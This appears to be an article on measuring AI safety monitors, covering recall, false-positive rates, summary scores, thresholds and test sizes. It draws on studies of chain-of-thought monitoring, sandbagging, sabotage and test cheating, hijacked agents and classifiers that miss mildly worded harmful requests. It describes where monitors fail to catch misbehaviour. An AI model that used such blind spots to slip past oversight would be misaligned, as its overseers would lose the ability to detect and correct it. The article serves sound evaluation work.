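| Kimi K3, FeedbackTrace | raw | 25 | 20 | 10 points |
| | graph | 29 | 15 | 28 points |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, FeedbackTrace | raw | 45 | 44 | 2 points |
| | graph | 47 | 42 | 10 points |
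| GPT-5.6 Luna, SilentSwap | raw | 42 | 26 | 32 points |
| | graph | 43 | 29 | 28 points |

With the graph, GLM-5.3's recall on FeedbackTrace rose from 46% to 54% and its false-positive rate fell from 36% to 16%. It raised fewer flags, 35 instead of 41, and more of them were correct. On SilentSwap, GPT-5.6 Luna caught one more positive case with the graph but raised three more false alarms, which is no evidence of improvement.

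GLM-5.3's false alarms fell from 18 to eight, and its detections rose from 23 to 27. With only 50 cases in each group, the rise in detections could easily be chance. The drop in false alarms would be fairly unlikely by chance, with a p-value of about 0.04 if the two sets of verdicts were independent. The other results make a real improvement more likely, because recall rose in all nine combinations of three monitors and three parts, and the FPR fell in eight. These nine results are not independent, since the monitors were tested on the same cases.

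GLM-5.3 is still far from a good monitor on this task. Even with the graph, it missed 23 of the 50 decisions that users cared about and flagged about one benign case in six.

*Beyond Content Safety* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes another monitor, which detects errors well, with few reported false alarms. It reads a model's reasoning one step at a time, looks for nine kinds of error, such as invalid logic, endless loops and missed conditions, and can stop the model as soon as it finds one. Its instructions include rules meant to prevent false alarms when the model is only exploring an idea.

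Rules like these could easily have produced another monitor that rarely flags anything, so the detection results matter. On a benchmark of 450 chains of reasoning, the best version located errors correctly in 392 (87.11%). This measure is more demanding than recall on chains that contain an error, because finding the faulty step is harder than noticing that something in the chain is wrong. The best rival, a model trained to score reasoning steps, scored more than 19 percentage points lower.

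Wang and colleagues describe the monitor's FPR on correct reasoning as "near-zero", which is hard to interpret without a count. If the monitor flagged two of 193 clean chains, for example, its FPR would be 1.04%, with an exact confidence interval from 0.1% to 3.7%. At the upper end, it would wrongly stop about one sound chain in 27. Wang and colleagues tried four language models as the monitor, and the detection figure of 87.11% comes from the best of them, so it should be paired only with that model's FPR.

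### When recall flatters

Recall can be just as misleading when the test has no benign cases. In AgentMonBench's main evaluation, every case contains a decision worth reporting, and the monitor has to say what it is. Working from the raw records in FeedbackTrace, GPT-5.6 Luna matched the reference answers slightly better (0.460) than GLM-5.3 (0.443) and Kimi K3 (0.420). Only a separate test with benign cases showed that Luna would have flagged almost everything. Deciding whether there is a problem is a different skill from describing one that is certainly there, and a monitor in live use has to make that decision first.

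Measured recall is also too high if the developers have already used the test to repair the monitor. When AgentTrust missed an action in the second set, Yang sometimes added a rule for it and kept the action in the test. Yang acknowledges that the results are therefore not a test on unseen cases. The 322 detections out of 344 show how well the repaired rules handle those actions, and recall on new ones is probably lower. The blocklist, which detected 51, didn't have this advantage, so the comparison is somewhat unfair to it.

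*Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, the study in which Llama Guard 3 flagged blunt requests far more often than mild ones, also points out that models tend to refuse blunt requests on their own. Most of a classifier's recall can therefore come from requests that would never have received a harmful answer.

The study's remedy is to measure recall on the requests that the model would answer, where a flag can prevent harm. However, there may be few such requests. At one level of bluntness, the model answered only 12. If a classifier caught six of them, the exact 95% confidence interval for its recall would run from 21% to 79%, too wide to rank it against most other classifiers.

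Monitor C's recall could be much lower if it were measured only on transcripts in which harm occurred. Suppose that in 15 of the 20 bad transcripts, the agent tried something harmful but lacked the permissions to do it, and that C caught all 15. Since C caught 16 bad transcripts in total, it would have caught only one of the five in which harm occurred. Its recall would then be 20% instead of 80%, with an exact interval from about 1% to 72%, while its FPR would still be 1.02%.

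The 15 other flags would still have some value, because an operator can learn from failed attempts what the agent is likely to try again. But the 20% is the relevant figure for how much harm the monitor would prevent.

### The published monitors on the invented test set

These studies used very different shares of positive cases, from about 7% in the classifier's test to 50% in AutoMonitor-Bench. Applying each monitor's recall and FPR to the invented test set, with its 20 positive and 980 benign transcripts, puts them on the same footing:

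| Monitor | Recall | FPR | Expected correct flags (of 20) | Expected false alarms (of 980) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor B | 10% | 0% | 2 | 0 |
| AgentTrust's blocklist | 11.6% | 0% | 2 | 0 |
| Advani's judge, 5% flag rate | 6% | about 4% | 1 | 37 |
| Advani's classifier, 5% flag rate | 51% | about 1.5% | 10 | 15 |
| GLM-5.3 with the graph, FeedbackTrace | 54% | 16% | 11 | 157 |
| Monitor C | 80% | 1.02% | 16 | 10 |
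| Gemini-2.5-Flash, plain prompt | 85% | 36% | 17 | 353 |
| AgentTrust, rules only | 94.6% | 2.3% | 19 | 22 |
| NeMo Guardrails | 100% | 96.2% | 20 | 943 |

The blocklist and Monitor B have almost the same results. The blocklist's false-positive rate of zero is less certain than Monitor B's because it comes from only 133 safe actions. The true rate could be as high as 2.2%, which would mean 22 false alarms for its two correct flags.

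Gemini-2.5-Flash's precision falls from about 70% on AutoMonitor-Bench, where half of the cases are positive, to less than 5% here.

However, the studies' tasks weren't equally hard, so the order of the rows is not a ranking. AutoMonitor-Bench pairs each example of misbehaviour with a benign answer to the same or a closely related task, so even its harmless cases can look suspicious. AgentTrust's safe actions include close relatives of dangerous ones, such as deleting one project folder instead of a whole disk, but each is a single action whose risk is often visible in the command itself. In FeedbackTrace, the monitor must judge which of an agent's many decisions a user would want to know about, and the agent may have done nothing wrong. GLM-5.3's FPR of 16% on FeedbackTrace and AgentTrust's 2.3% on shell commands are therefore weak evidence of which monitor is better. A fair comparison would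 require running both on the same cases.

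## Which summary scores expose a monitor that detects little?

Developers who compare many monitors often want a single number for each, and some of those numbers reward silence just as the FPR does. Five common scores combine the four counts (TP, FP, FN and TN) into one figure. On the invented test set they give:

| Score | Formula | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / all cases | 98.0% | 98.2% | 98.6% | 2.0% |
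| F1 | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | 0 | 0.18 | 0.70 | 0.04 |
| Balanced accuracy | (recall + 1 − FPR) / 2 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.89 | 0.50 |
| Matthews correlation | (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)) | undefined | 0.31 | 0.69 | undefined |
| g-mean² | recall × (1 − FPR) | 0 | 0.10 | 0.79 | 0 |

Accuracy, the share of all cases that a monitor judges correctly, is the only one of the five on which Monitor A looks good. It puts A just 0.6 percentage points behind C. Compared with never flagging, each correct flag adds one correct verdict and each false alarm removes one:

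accuracy = accuracy of never flagging + (TP − FP) / all cases

Monitor C correctly judges 16 transcripts that A gets wrong and misjudges ten that A gets right, so it judges six more correctly overall. A monitor is more accurate than A only if more than half of its flags are correct. At a base rate of 0.1%, 7% of C's flags would be correct, and its accuracy would be 99.0%, compared with 99.9% for A.

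### Finley's tornadoes

Meteorologists discovered this problem in 1884. That spring, Sergeant John Finley of the US Army Signal Corps forecast twice a day whether conditions in each of 18 districts favoured tornadoes. Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, gives the pooled results:

| | Tornado | No tornado | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finley forecast a tornado | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| Finley forecast no tornado | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
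| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley was right 2,708 times out of 2,803, an accuracy of 96.6%. Two months after he published, the geologist G. K. Gilbert pointed out that forecasting "no tornado" every time would have been right 98.2% of the time. Finley's accuracy was lower because his 100 tornado forecasts included 28 hits and 72 false alarms.

The forecasts were still useful. Finley predicted 55% of the tornadoes and raised a false alarm on only 2.6% of the other occasions. Accuracy doesn't reflect this because it treats a missed tornado and a false alarm as equally bad. If missing a tornado is as bad as three false alarms, his 28 hits outweigh his 72 false alarms. According to Murphy, Nichols argued in 1890 that more important events justify a warning at lower probabilities.

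Accuracy can even be perfect where there is nothing to detect. CAWCR's *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts* mentions that some districts had 100% accuracy for all three months. A district with no tornadoes would score 100% if Finley never forecast one there.

Finley's critics proposed several of the scores that evaluators use today. The philosopher C. S. Peirce imagined that an infallible forecaster had made a share i of the forecasts and that someone guessing at random had made the rest. If the guesser flags a share f of the cases, then:

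recall = i + (1 − i) × f

FPR = (1 − i) × f

Subtracting the second line from the first gives Peirce's index, i = recall − FPR, the same difference that distinguishes a monitor's skill from how rarely it flags. The index is 0.52 for Finley and zero for someone who never forecasts a tornado. Balanced accuracy rescales this index to (1 + i) / 2, so it is 0.50 for Monitors A and D and, on average, for any monitor that flags at random.

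### F1 and the Matthews correlation

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, a kind of average that stays low if either is low. It leaves out true negatives, so the 980 harmless transcripts that Monitor A passed don't raise its score.

Monitor D does badly on F1 only because positive cases are rare in the invented test set. A monitor that flags everything has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the base rate, so its F1 is 2 × base rate / (1 + base rate), which is 0.04 at a base rate of 2% but 0.67 at 50%. In the AgentTrust comparison, about half of the actions labelled safe or dangerous were dangerous. NeMo Guardrails flagged almost everything and scored 0.67 on F1, while the blocklist that flagged almost nothing scored 0.21. Both did badly on g-mean², where NeMo scored 0.04 and the blocklist 0.12.

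Gilbert had noticed this dependence on the base rate in one of his own measures, TP / (TP + FP + FN), which always ranks forecasts in the same order as F1. He rejected it as a fair measure of skill because it rises as the event becomes more common. Murphy notes that later meteorologists reinvented the measure at least twice under new names.

The Matthews correlation is the ordinary correlation coefficient between flags and labels when each is coded as 0 or 1. It runs from −1, where every verdict is wrong, to 1, where every verdict is right. Its square is an index that the mathematician M. H. Doolittle published in 1885, and it is the product of two gaps:

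(recall − FPR) × (precision − share of unflagged cases that are positive)

For Monitor B, this is 0.10 × (1 − 0.018), or 0.098, and its square root, the Matthews correlation, is 0.31. That is three times B's g-mean² because B's precision is perfect. But B raised only two flags, so one false alarm would cut its Matthews correlation to 0.25 and leave its g-mean² at 0.10.

### Zero divided by zero

The Matthews correlation for Monitors A and D is undefined because it is zero divided by zero, and so is Monitor A's precision. An evaluator has to enter 0, enter 1 or leave the value out, and that choice can change the ranking when a published score is an average over categories.

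The documentation of *precision_score*, a function in the widely used Python machine-learning library scikit-learn, has an example with six cases in three categories. The classifier assigns all six to one category and is right about two. Its precision is 0.33 for that category and undefined for the other two, because it assigns no cases to them. By default, the function returns 0 for an undefined precision and gives a warning, but users can set it to return 1. The average precision over the three categories is 0.11 with zeros and 0.78 with ones. Leaving out the undefined values gives 0.33.

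F1 has the same problem in any category with no positive cases and no flags. scikit-learn's *f1_score* returns 0 by default, and users can change this to 1 or to a missing value, which the function excludes from averages.

To see the effect on the invented monitors, suppose that the 1,000 transcripts come from 50 customers with 20 transcripts each, and that ten of the customers have two bad transcripts each. Monitor C catches both at six of these customers and one of the two at the other four. Its ten false alarms fall on ten different customers with no bad transcripts. The average F1 per customer is then:

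| Value for an empty F1 | Monitor A | Monitor C |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.17 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| left out | 0 | 0.43 |

Counting undefined F1 scores as 1 gives monitor A, which never flags anything, a higher average than monitor C, which finds 16 of the 20 bad transcripts. A scores 1 at each of the 40 customers with no bad transcripts, while C scores 0 at any of those customers where it raises a false alarm. Adding up the counts for all customers before calculating F1 avoids the problem and gives 0 for A and 0.70 for C.

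Published benchmarks differ in how they score precision or recall when the denominator is zero, sometimes within one paper. In one part of AgentMonBench, monitors look for requirements that the researchers deleted from a task description, and Sun and colleagues score the answers with two versions of F1. When they match answers to deleted requirements by meaning, they set precision or recall to 1 if its denominator is zero. When they match by location in the code, a zero denominator gives 0. The difference hardly matters there, because each task has about five deleted requirements, so a silent monitor has zero recall and scores 0 on both versions. On a test with many clean tasks, the first convention would give a silent monitor full marks on each clean task.

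Other papers leave such values out. *OwlSight* (2026), which presents a monitor for language models' written reasoning, assigns no g-mean² to a group that contains only positive or only negative cases. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) prints a question mark in place of precision when a model made fewer than three predictions for a category. Monitor B raised only two flags, so this rule would replace its 100% precision with a question mark. Under a rule that omits only undefined values, B's average precision per customer would still be 100%, because the average would cover only the one or two customers where B raised a flag.

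### OpenAI's case for g-mean²

OpenAI uses g-mean² to track whether people can still oversee its models by reading their chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan, Wang and colleagues define monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict a given property of an agent's actions, such as whether the agent is cheating on a test, from what the monitor can see of the agent. They mostly used one monitor, GPT-5 Thinking, to read the output of many models.

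Those models misbehave at different rates, which is the main reason why the researchers reject accuracy and F1. If one model cheats more often than another, a monitor can get a higher F1 on it without being any better at recognising cheating. Monitor C's scores show how large this effect can be when recall and FPR stay the same:

| Base rate | Accuracy | F1 | Matthews correlation | Balanced accuracy | g-mean² |
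|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 89.5% | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| 2% | 98.6% | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| 0.1% | 99.0% | 0.13 | 0.24 | 0.89 | 0.79 |

The researchers also object that F1 can be high for a monitor that flags everything. The g-mean² of a monitor that flags everything or nothing is always zero, because one of its two factors is zero.

Balanced accuracy also stays the same at every base rate, but it gives both kinds of degenerate monitor a score of 0.50. The standard geometric mean is √(recall × (1 − FPR)). Guan and colleagues drop the square root to penalise failures more sharply and make the score easier to read. When the FPR is close to zero, as it often is for their monitors, g-mean² nearly equals recall.

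Two other studies show this. *Value Leakage* (2026) tests whether a model's values shift its answers and whether its reasoning reveals that influence. In one experiment, the monitor had almost no false alarms on any model tested, so the differences in g-mean² came mostly from recall. Ranking the models by FPR would have shown almost no difference between them. *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (2026) studies nudges that change a model's answers. In two of its settings, g-mean² was low for implicit nudges because they rarely left a detectable trace in the reasoning, so the monitor rarely flagged anything.

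A low g-mean² can also come from too many false positives. In OpenAI's tests for misbehaviour such as sabotage and cheating, Guan and colleagues found that false positives caused most of the low scores, while recall was fairly high in all but one group of tests. Some of these false positives were arguably correct, because the monitor had flagged a model that attempted sabotage and failed, and the labels counted only successful sabotage. Readers need recall and the FPR alongside g-mean² to tell whether a monitor is missing misbehaviour or flagging too much.

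### Where g-mean² itself misleads

A monitor with 64% recall and no false alarms has a g-mean² of 0.64. So does one with 80% recall and an FPR of 20%, because 0.8 × 0.8 is also 0.64. On the invented test set, they would perform very differently:

| | Recall 64%, FPR 0% | Recall 80%, FPR 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Correct flags (of 20) | about 13 | 16 |
| False alarms (of 980) | 0 | 196 |
| Precision | 100% | 7.5% |
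| g-mean² | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| F1 | 0.78 | 0.14 |
| Matthews correlation | 0.80 | 0.21 |

The second monitor catches three more bad transcripts but adds 196 false alarms. Few operators would consider the two monitors equally good. F1 and the Matthews correlation differ between them because both scores depend on precision, and so on the base rate. That dependence is a flaw when researchers compare models that misbehave at different rates, but an operator who knows roughly how rare misbehaviour is needs a score that takes that rarity into account.

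Small changes in an already low FPR hardly affect g-mean² either. If Monitor C raised one false alarm instead of ten, its g-mean² would rise only from 0.79 to 0.80, but its precision at a base rate of 0.1% would rise from 7% to 44%.

The g-mean² score ranks a coin toss above Monitor B. Guan and colleagues give a random monitor's score as 0.25, which is correct for one that flags half of all cases. A monitor that flags a random share f scores f × (1 − f), or about 0.01 if it flags 1%. Monitor B scores 0.10, although both of its flags were right and a coin toss would raise about 490 false alarms. Balanced accuracy and the Matthews correlation both rank B above the coin toss. A g-mean² below 0.25 is therefore a sign of a serious fault, but it doesn't show that the monitor is worse than guessing.

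Some versions of g-mean² don't penalize false positives. In one group of OpenAI's tests, a model solves a mathematics or physics problem that has a few known solution paths, and the monitor has to find evidence of one of those paths in the model's reasoning. A model that gets the wrong answer may still have followed a valid path and made an arithmetic mistake, so there are no reliable negative cases. The researchers therefore set the true-negative rate (1 − FPR) to 1, which makes g-mean² equal to recall. A monitor that always answered yes would then score 1, so they separately tested their monitors on handwritten negative cases to rule this out.

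Another group of tests compares a model's behaviour with and without an intervention. Suppose a model picks a certain answer 25% of the time without a hint and 85% of the time with one. Guan and colleagues can't tell which individual answers the hint caused, but it must account for at least 60 of the 85 percentage points, or about 71% of those answers. They therefore give a monitor full marks for recall if it flags at least that share.

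In their example, the model follows the hint 80% of the time and guesses otherwise, so the hint causes 94% of the hinted answers. A monitor that flags 71% of the hinted answers can catch at most three quarters of the influenced ones, yet its recall term is 1. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) objects that, in general, this term is only an upper limit on the share of influenced answers that the monitor catches. It proposes calculating a second score from the lower limit. The two limits are equal if the model never gives the hinted answer without the hint.

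These tests also need a separate penalty for false alarms. Harmless cases without the intervention are usually easy, and many of them together can hide failures on harder cases. If a monitor passes all of 900 easy cases but flags half of 100 hard ones, its pooled false-positive rate is 5%. OpenAI's version of g-mean² multiplies recall by the geometric mean of the two groups' true-negative rates. In this example, that mean is √(1 × 0.5), or 0.71, while the pooled true-negative rate is 0.95.

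Too few positive cases can make any of these scores meaningless. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) released code for g-mean² and described an apparent fall in the score while OpenAI was training a frontier model. The test was for sandbagging, or deliberately answering badly. Late in training, the model had mostly stopped sandbagging, and many of the cases counted as positive were ordinary mistakes that the monitor had no reason to flag.

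The researchers now use one part of the samples to decide whether a problem shows a real effect and the rest to calculate the score. With this check, fewer than 10% of the problems qualified late in training, so the researchers no longer report a score for that period. In tests without an intervention, they report nothing if there are fewer than three positive cases. This is a low threshold, because a monitor that catches three out of three has an exact 95% interval for recall of 29% to 100%.

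### Choosing a threshold by a score

Developers also use summary scores to set thresholds, and the choice of score can push a monitor towards silence or towards constant alarms. In the bell-curve example, with harmless scores centred on 0 and bad ones on 2, a base rate of 2% gives these results per 1,000 transcripts:

| Score to maximise | Threshold | Correct flags (of 20) | False alarms (of 980) |
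|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 2.9 | 3 | 2 |
| Balanced accuracy | 1.0 | 17 | 155 |

Choosing the threshold that maximises accuracy produces a monitor much like Monitor B. At a base rate of 0.1%, the threshold would rise to 4.5 and recall would fall below 1%. *OwlSight* instead maximises balanced accuracy on separate validation data, which avoids this problem because a threshold that flags nothing scores only 0.50. But balanced accuracy gives the 20 bad transcripts together as much weight as the 980 harmless ones, so the threshold it selects here produces nine false alarms for each correct flag.

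### Recall at a fixed false-positive rate

An evaluator who knows how many false alarms reviewers can handle can choose an acceptable FPR, such as 1%, adjust each monitor's threshold to meet it on harmless cases, and compare the recall each achieves. Guan and colleagues describe this as common practice in research on controlling AI agents, where ordinary production traffic often serves as the harmless cases, but they leave it to future work.

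A monitor can't score well in this comparison just by flagging very little, because every monitor is allowed the same false-positive rate. If Monitor B is Monitor C with a higher threshold, the two have the same recall once the evaluator resets the threshold. If B is a list of rules with no threshold to adjust, its recall stays at 10%. Adding random flags until B reached the allowed false-positive rate would raise its recall only to about 11%. Random flags would raise the recall of Monitor A, which gives every transcript the same verdict, to about 1%.

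The method needs enough harmless cases to locate the threshold. With 50, the measured FPR can be 0% or 2% but nothing in between, so a limit of 1% means allowing no false alarms. The evaluator then has to put the threshold at the highest score among the 50 harmless cases, so a single odd case can determine the threshold.

If the scores have no ties, the true FPR at that threshold has about a 60% chance (0.99⁵⁰) of exceeding 1%. In nine out of ten such tests, it will be between 0.1% and 5.8%. Over that range, the bell-curve monitor's recall varies from 14% to 67%, compared with 37% at a true FPR of 1%. Two evaluators with different samples of 50 could therefore report very different values of "recall at 1% FPR" for the same monitor.

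With 980 harmless transcripts, the limit allows nine false alarms, and the threshold depends on the tenth-highest score instead of the highest. The true FPR will then usually lie between about 0.55% and 1.6%, and recall between 29% and 44%. Those ranges don't include the error from measuring recall on only 20 positive cases. Monitor C raised ten false alarms, an FPR of 1.02%, so its threshold would have to rise slightly to meet the limit.

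### What AUROC hides

The AUROC is the chance that a monitor scores a random positive case above a random benign one, with ties counted as half. It takes every threshold into account, so nobody has to choose one. A monitor that gives every case the same score has an AUROC of 0.5, so the AUROC exposes Monitor A if A is a broken script that does this.

AUROC doesn't expose a bad threshold on a good monitor. The bell-curve monitor's AUROC stays at 0.92 when raising the threshold from 2 to 4 cuts its recall from 50% to 2.3%. If Monitors A, B, C and D are one monitor at four thresholds, they all have the same AUROC. An operator who installs the monitor with A's threshold will detect nothing, however high the AUROC is.

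Software can also calculate an AUROC from a monitor's yes-or-no verdicts instead of its scores. This AUROC equals the monitor's balanced accuracy at the threshold in use, which would be 0.55 for Monitor B.

Even as a measure of how well a monitor ranks cases, AUROC gives most of its weight to thresholds that nobody would use. An operator who can tolerate an FPR of 1% has no interest in how the monitor performs at 30% or 70%. All of these monitors have an AUROC of 0.92:

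| How the scores are distributed | Recall at an FPR of 1% |
|---|---|
| 84% of bad cases score above every harmless case, and the rest look harmless | 84% |
| Two overlapping bell curves, centred on 0 and 2 | 37% |
| 84% of harmless cases score below every bad case, and the rest look bad | 6% |

The monitor in the last row clears most harmless cases, but it can't distinguish the other 16% from misbehaviour. To keep its FPR at 1%, an operator would have to raise the threshold until the monitor missed 94% of the cases of misbehaviour.

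## How should evaluators report a monitor's results?

Accuracy, F1 and g-mean² are all calculated from the same four counts (true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives). A reader can't recover the counts from one of those scores, so evaluators should publish the counts first and then add whatever score they prefer. In *Artificial Intelligence Models for Pediatric Lung Sound Analysis*, a review of medical AI tests, the reviewers tried to reconstruct missing counts from the rates and the sizes of the two groups, but many studies had not published enough figures to make this possible.

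A full report has ten parts:

| What to report | Reason |
|---|---|
| True positives, false positives, false negatives and true negatives | Readers can calculate every basic rate from them and check the published ones. |
| Total number of flags | Two flags can't produce more than two false alarms, or catch more than two bad cases. |
| Number of positive and benign cases, and the source of each group | The test designer chooses both, and invented attacks may be easier to detect than real ones. |
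| The unit counted, such as a call, a transcript or an episode | A probe that flags 5% of calls can interrupt more than half of all episodes. |
| How the evaluators set the threshold, and on which data | A threshold chosen on the test cases will usually do worse on new ones. |
| An interval for each rate, with an exact bound where the count is zero | Zero false alarms in 50 cases still allows an FPR of 5.8%. |
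| Recall for each type of bad behaviour and FPR for each type of benign case | An average can hide a type that the monitor never catches. |
| Precision at stated base rates | Monitor C's precision is 61.5% at a base rate of 2% but 7% at 0.1%. |
| Failed or unreadable outputs, and how the evaluators counted them | If failures count as "no flag", a broken monitor has a perfect FPR. |
| Results for a monitor that never flags and for a random one with the same flag rate | The first exposes scores that reward silence, and the second shows what luck alone would achieve. |

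### Monitors B and C in full

"Monitor B has a 0% false-positive rate" is true, but a buyer can't tell from it that B missed 18 of the 20 bad transcripts. A fuller version takes three sentences:

> Monitor B flagged 2 of 1,000 transcripts. It caught 2 of the 20 that contained bad behaviour (recall 10%, 95% interval 1% to 32%) and raised no false alarms on the other 980 (FPR 0%, upper bound 0.31%). If one transcript in 1,000 were bad, between 3% and 100% of the monitor's flags would be correct.

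The same three sentences for Monitor C are:

> Monitor C flagged 26 of the same 1,000 transcripts. It caught 16 of the 20 that contained bad behaviour (recall 80%, 95% interval 56% to 94%) and raised 10 false alarms on the other 980 (FPR 1.02%, 95% interval 0.5% to 1.9%). If one transcript in 1,000 contained bad behaviour, between 4% and 14% of the monitor's flags would be correct.

The precision ranges hold recall at its measured value and vary only the false-positive rate. A buyer can now see that C caught eight times as many bad transcripts as B but also raised ten false alarms. B's flags may be far more reliable than C's, but the test was too small to show it.

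Both reports would share a note on the test set, saying where the 20 bad transcripts came from, who labelled them and how the evaluators set each threshold. The two baselines fit in a small table:

| Monitor | Flags | Correct flags (of 20) | False alarms (of 980) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, which never flags | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Random monitor with B's flag rate, on average | 2 | 0.04 | 1.96 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 0 |
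| Random monitor with C's flag rate, on average | 26 | 0.5 | 25.5 |
| C | 26 | 16 | 10 |

Both B and C do far better than random flagging, but B's only advantage over A is its two detections.

### How many cases a test needs

To show with 95% confidence that a monitor's FPR is below 0.1%, an evaluator needs 2,995 benign cases with no false positives, or about 3,000 by the rule of three. But a good monitor can easily fail this test. One with a true FPR of 0.05%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of producing no false positives in 3,000 benign cases. Even one with a true FPR of 0.01% would fail about a quarter of the time.

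An evaluator can allow for a few false alarms by testing more benign cases. To bring the exact bound below 0.1%, the test needs about 4,740 benign cases if there is one false positive and about 6,300 if there are two. The evaluator has to choose the number of cases beforehand, because adding cases after each false alarm until the bound looks good would make the bound too optimistic.

For recall, *A simple nomogram for sample size for estimating sensitivity and specificity* gives a formula that medical researchers use for "sensitivity", their name for recall:

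positive cases needed = 1.96² × recall × (1 − recall) / L²

L is the margin of error on either side. For a recall near 80% and a margin of 10 percentage points, the test set needs 3.84 × 0.16 / 0.01, or about 62, positive cases. The invented test set has only 20, which is why C's interval for recall is 38 points wide.

The formula uses the textbook interval, which is slightly too narrow for small samples. *An Elaboration on Sample Size Planning* uses exact intervals instead. If a monitor catches 50 of 62 positive cases, the exact interval runs from about 69% to 90%, a little wider than planned. About 70 positive cases would bring the width down to 20 points.

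Halving the margin of error takes roughly four times as many cases. *G6PD testing in support of treatment and elimination of malaria*, which advises on how to evaluate tests for an enzyme deficiency, recommends testing 264 people with the deficiency to measure a sensitivity of 80% with an interval 10 percentage points wide.

These sample sizes apply to each group that gets its own rate. An evaluator who wants to estimate recall to within 10 percentage points for each of three types of misbehaviour needs about 62 examples of each type, or 186 in total. The cases must also be independent, so ten attempts at one task may add little more information than one attempt would.

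An evaluator who samples transcripts at random from live traffic also has to divide the number of bad transcripts needed by the base rate to get the sample size. Finding 62 bad transcripts would take a sample of about 3,100 at a base rate of 2%, but about 62,000 at 0.1%. Few teams can label that many, so most tests use bad transcripts that somebody built or collected.

### Reporting a live monitor that has been quiet

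Evaluators seldom publish the results of a monitor that flagged nothing in live use, and when they do, it is tempting to present the lack of flags as success. Wu (2026) was more careful in *Mechanizing the User's Eye*. Wu runs a system of AI agents that writes digests and analyses, and built a monitor to find outputs in which the system had turned an internal error into fluent, plausible text. In one earlier incident, the agents had written up captured error pages as a "platform crisis".

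The monitor read the system's outputs for 12 days in its final mode and flagged nothing. Wu had fixed the analysis rules before looking at those results, and one rule was that a quiet period is an absence of evidence. The precision was therefore "undefined", though Wu admits being strongly tempted to write "100% precision (no false positives!)".

The monitor's earlier offline test supports that caution. Its fixed rules caught all six of the known failures they were built to catch and flagged none of four sound outputs, but they missed all four examples of new kinds of failure. A count of zero out of four has an exact upper bound of 53%, so the test gives very little information about either the FPR or recall on new failures. On its first live run, a rule that looks for repeated filler text wrongly flagged star ratings from about ten sources. The four sound outputs evidently included nothing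 similar.

Wu also recorded ten silent failures in the monitor itself. For five days, the monitor read three disabled jobs instead of the live ones, while its daily log recorded success. This is one person's account of their own system, written with help from the AI model that helped build the monitor, but the reported failures make it more credible than a clean record would.

### Planted test cases

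A planted test case would probably have exposed the fault with the disabled jobs on the first day. To run this test, evaluators insert a known bad case into live traffic where real cases enter, so that it passes through every step from data collection to the reviewer's queue. If no flag reaches the reviewer, some step may have failed.

Airports have used the method for years. Weapons are so rare in luggage that many airports project stored X-ray images of them onto images of real bags, to keep the security officers alert and to find those who miss too much. Many countries require it, according to Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*

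Planted cases can serve two purposes in testing an AI monitor, and each purpose needs different cases. One is to check that the monitor is still running, and for this evaluators should replay cases it has caught before. A working monitor with fixed rules should catch all of them again, so a single miss is a warning. Even Monitor B can pass this check if evaluators replay the two bad transcripts it flagged in the test.

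Evaluators need new cases to estimate recall, but a single miss on a new case is weak evidence that a monitor has broken. When working normally, Monitor C, with a recall of 80%, would miss one new case in five, but it would miss three in a row only 0.8% of the time. Monitor B would miss three in a row 73% of the time even when working normally, so a run of misses would be little evidence that it had broken.

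For each known failure, Wu also switched off the monitor's rule for catching it and confirmed that the failure then got through, which shows that the detection depends on that rule. Wu had reason to be suspicious, because the same system had once contained 67 checks that ran empty commands for months without anyone noticing.

Recall on planted cases can be much higher than recall on real incidents. In the airport study, screeners rated 24% of the planted images as showing visible artifacts, and someone who learns to spot an artifact may still miss a real weapon. Still, at one European airport, screeners' results on planted images predicted how well they caught testers carrying real prohibited items. The quality of the collection matters, and *Using Threat Image Projection Data* recommends a large library of items representative of what screeners should find, and pooling many results before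 judging any screener.

Language-model monitors can show an even larger gap. An evaluator who tested Llama Guard 3 by planting only bluntly worded requests would report more than six times the recall that the monitor achieves on mildly worded ones.

Planted cases also need harmless counterparts. *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (2026) describes a test in which researchers put one error into each of 100 synthetic bundles of financial audit documents and confirmed that it was there. The results were statistically indistinguishable from those for clean bundles. A flag on a planted case is weak evidence of detection if the monitor flags the clean version just as often.

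Finally, evaluators should keep planted cases out of the live figures. Suppose C reads 10,000 transcripts, of which ten are bad. It would raise about eight correct flags and 102 false alarms, a precision of 7%. If evaluators added 100 planted cases and C caught 80 of them, its precision would appear to be 46%.

### Existing guidance

Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki's study of hijacked agents ends with seven recommendations for evaluating such detectors. Most of them respond to a failure that the researchers had measured:

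| Recommendation | A finding that supports it |
|---|---|
| Report AUROC together with precision at a fixed threshold and stated attack rates, with intervals | A detector with an AUROC of 0.879 had a precision of 7.6% at a 2% attack rate |
| Describe the harmless records, and split FPR and recall by type | The same detector flagged hard negatives more than three times as often as ordinary records |
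| Report how many tool calls involve tools seen in training, and test on new tools | Adding tool counts to a behaviour-based detector raised its AUROC by 0.049 with familiar tools but lowered it by 0.043 when every tool was unfamiliar |
| Set thresholds without test data, and check them on each test set | A neural network with a threshold set to catch 80% of attacks caught 68% in the test |
| Include a simple text-based detector, and vary the features that an attacker controls | On AgentDojo, a search for five fixed phrases had an AUROC of 0.998 |
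| When testing on a new benchmark, also train a detector there, and state how failed attacks count | Adding failed attacks to the negatives raised one detector's AUROC on AgentDojo from 0.473 to 0.626 |
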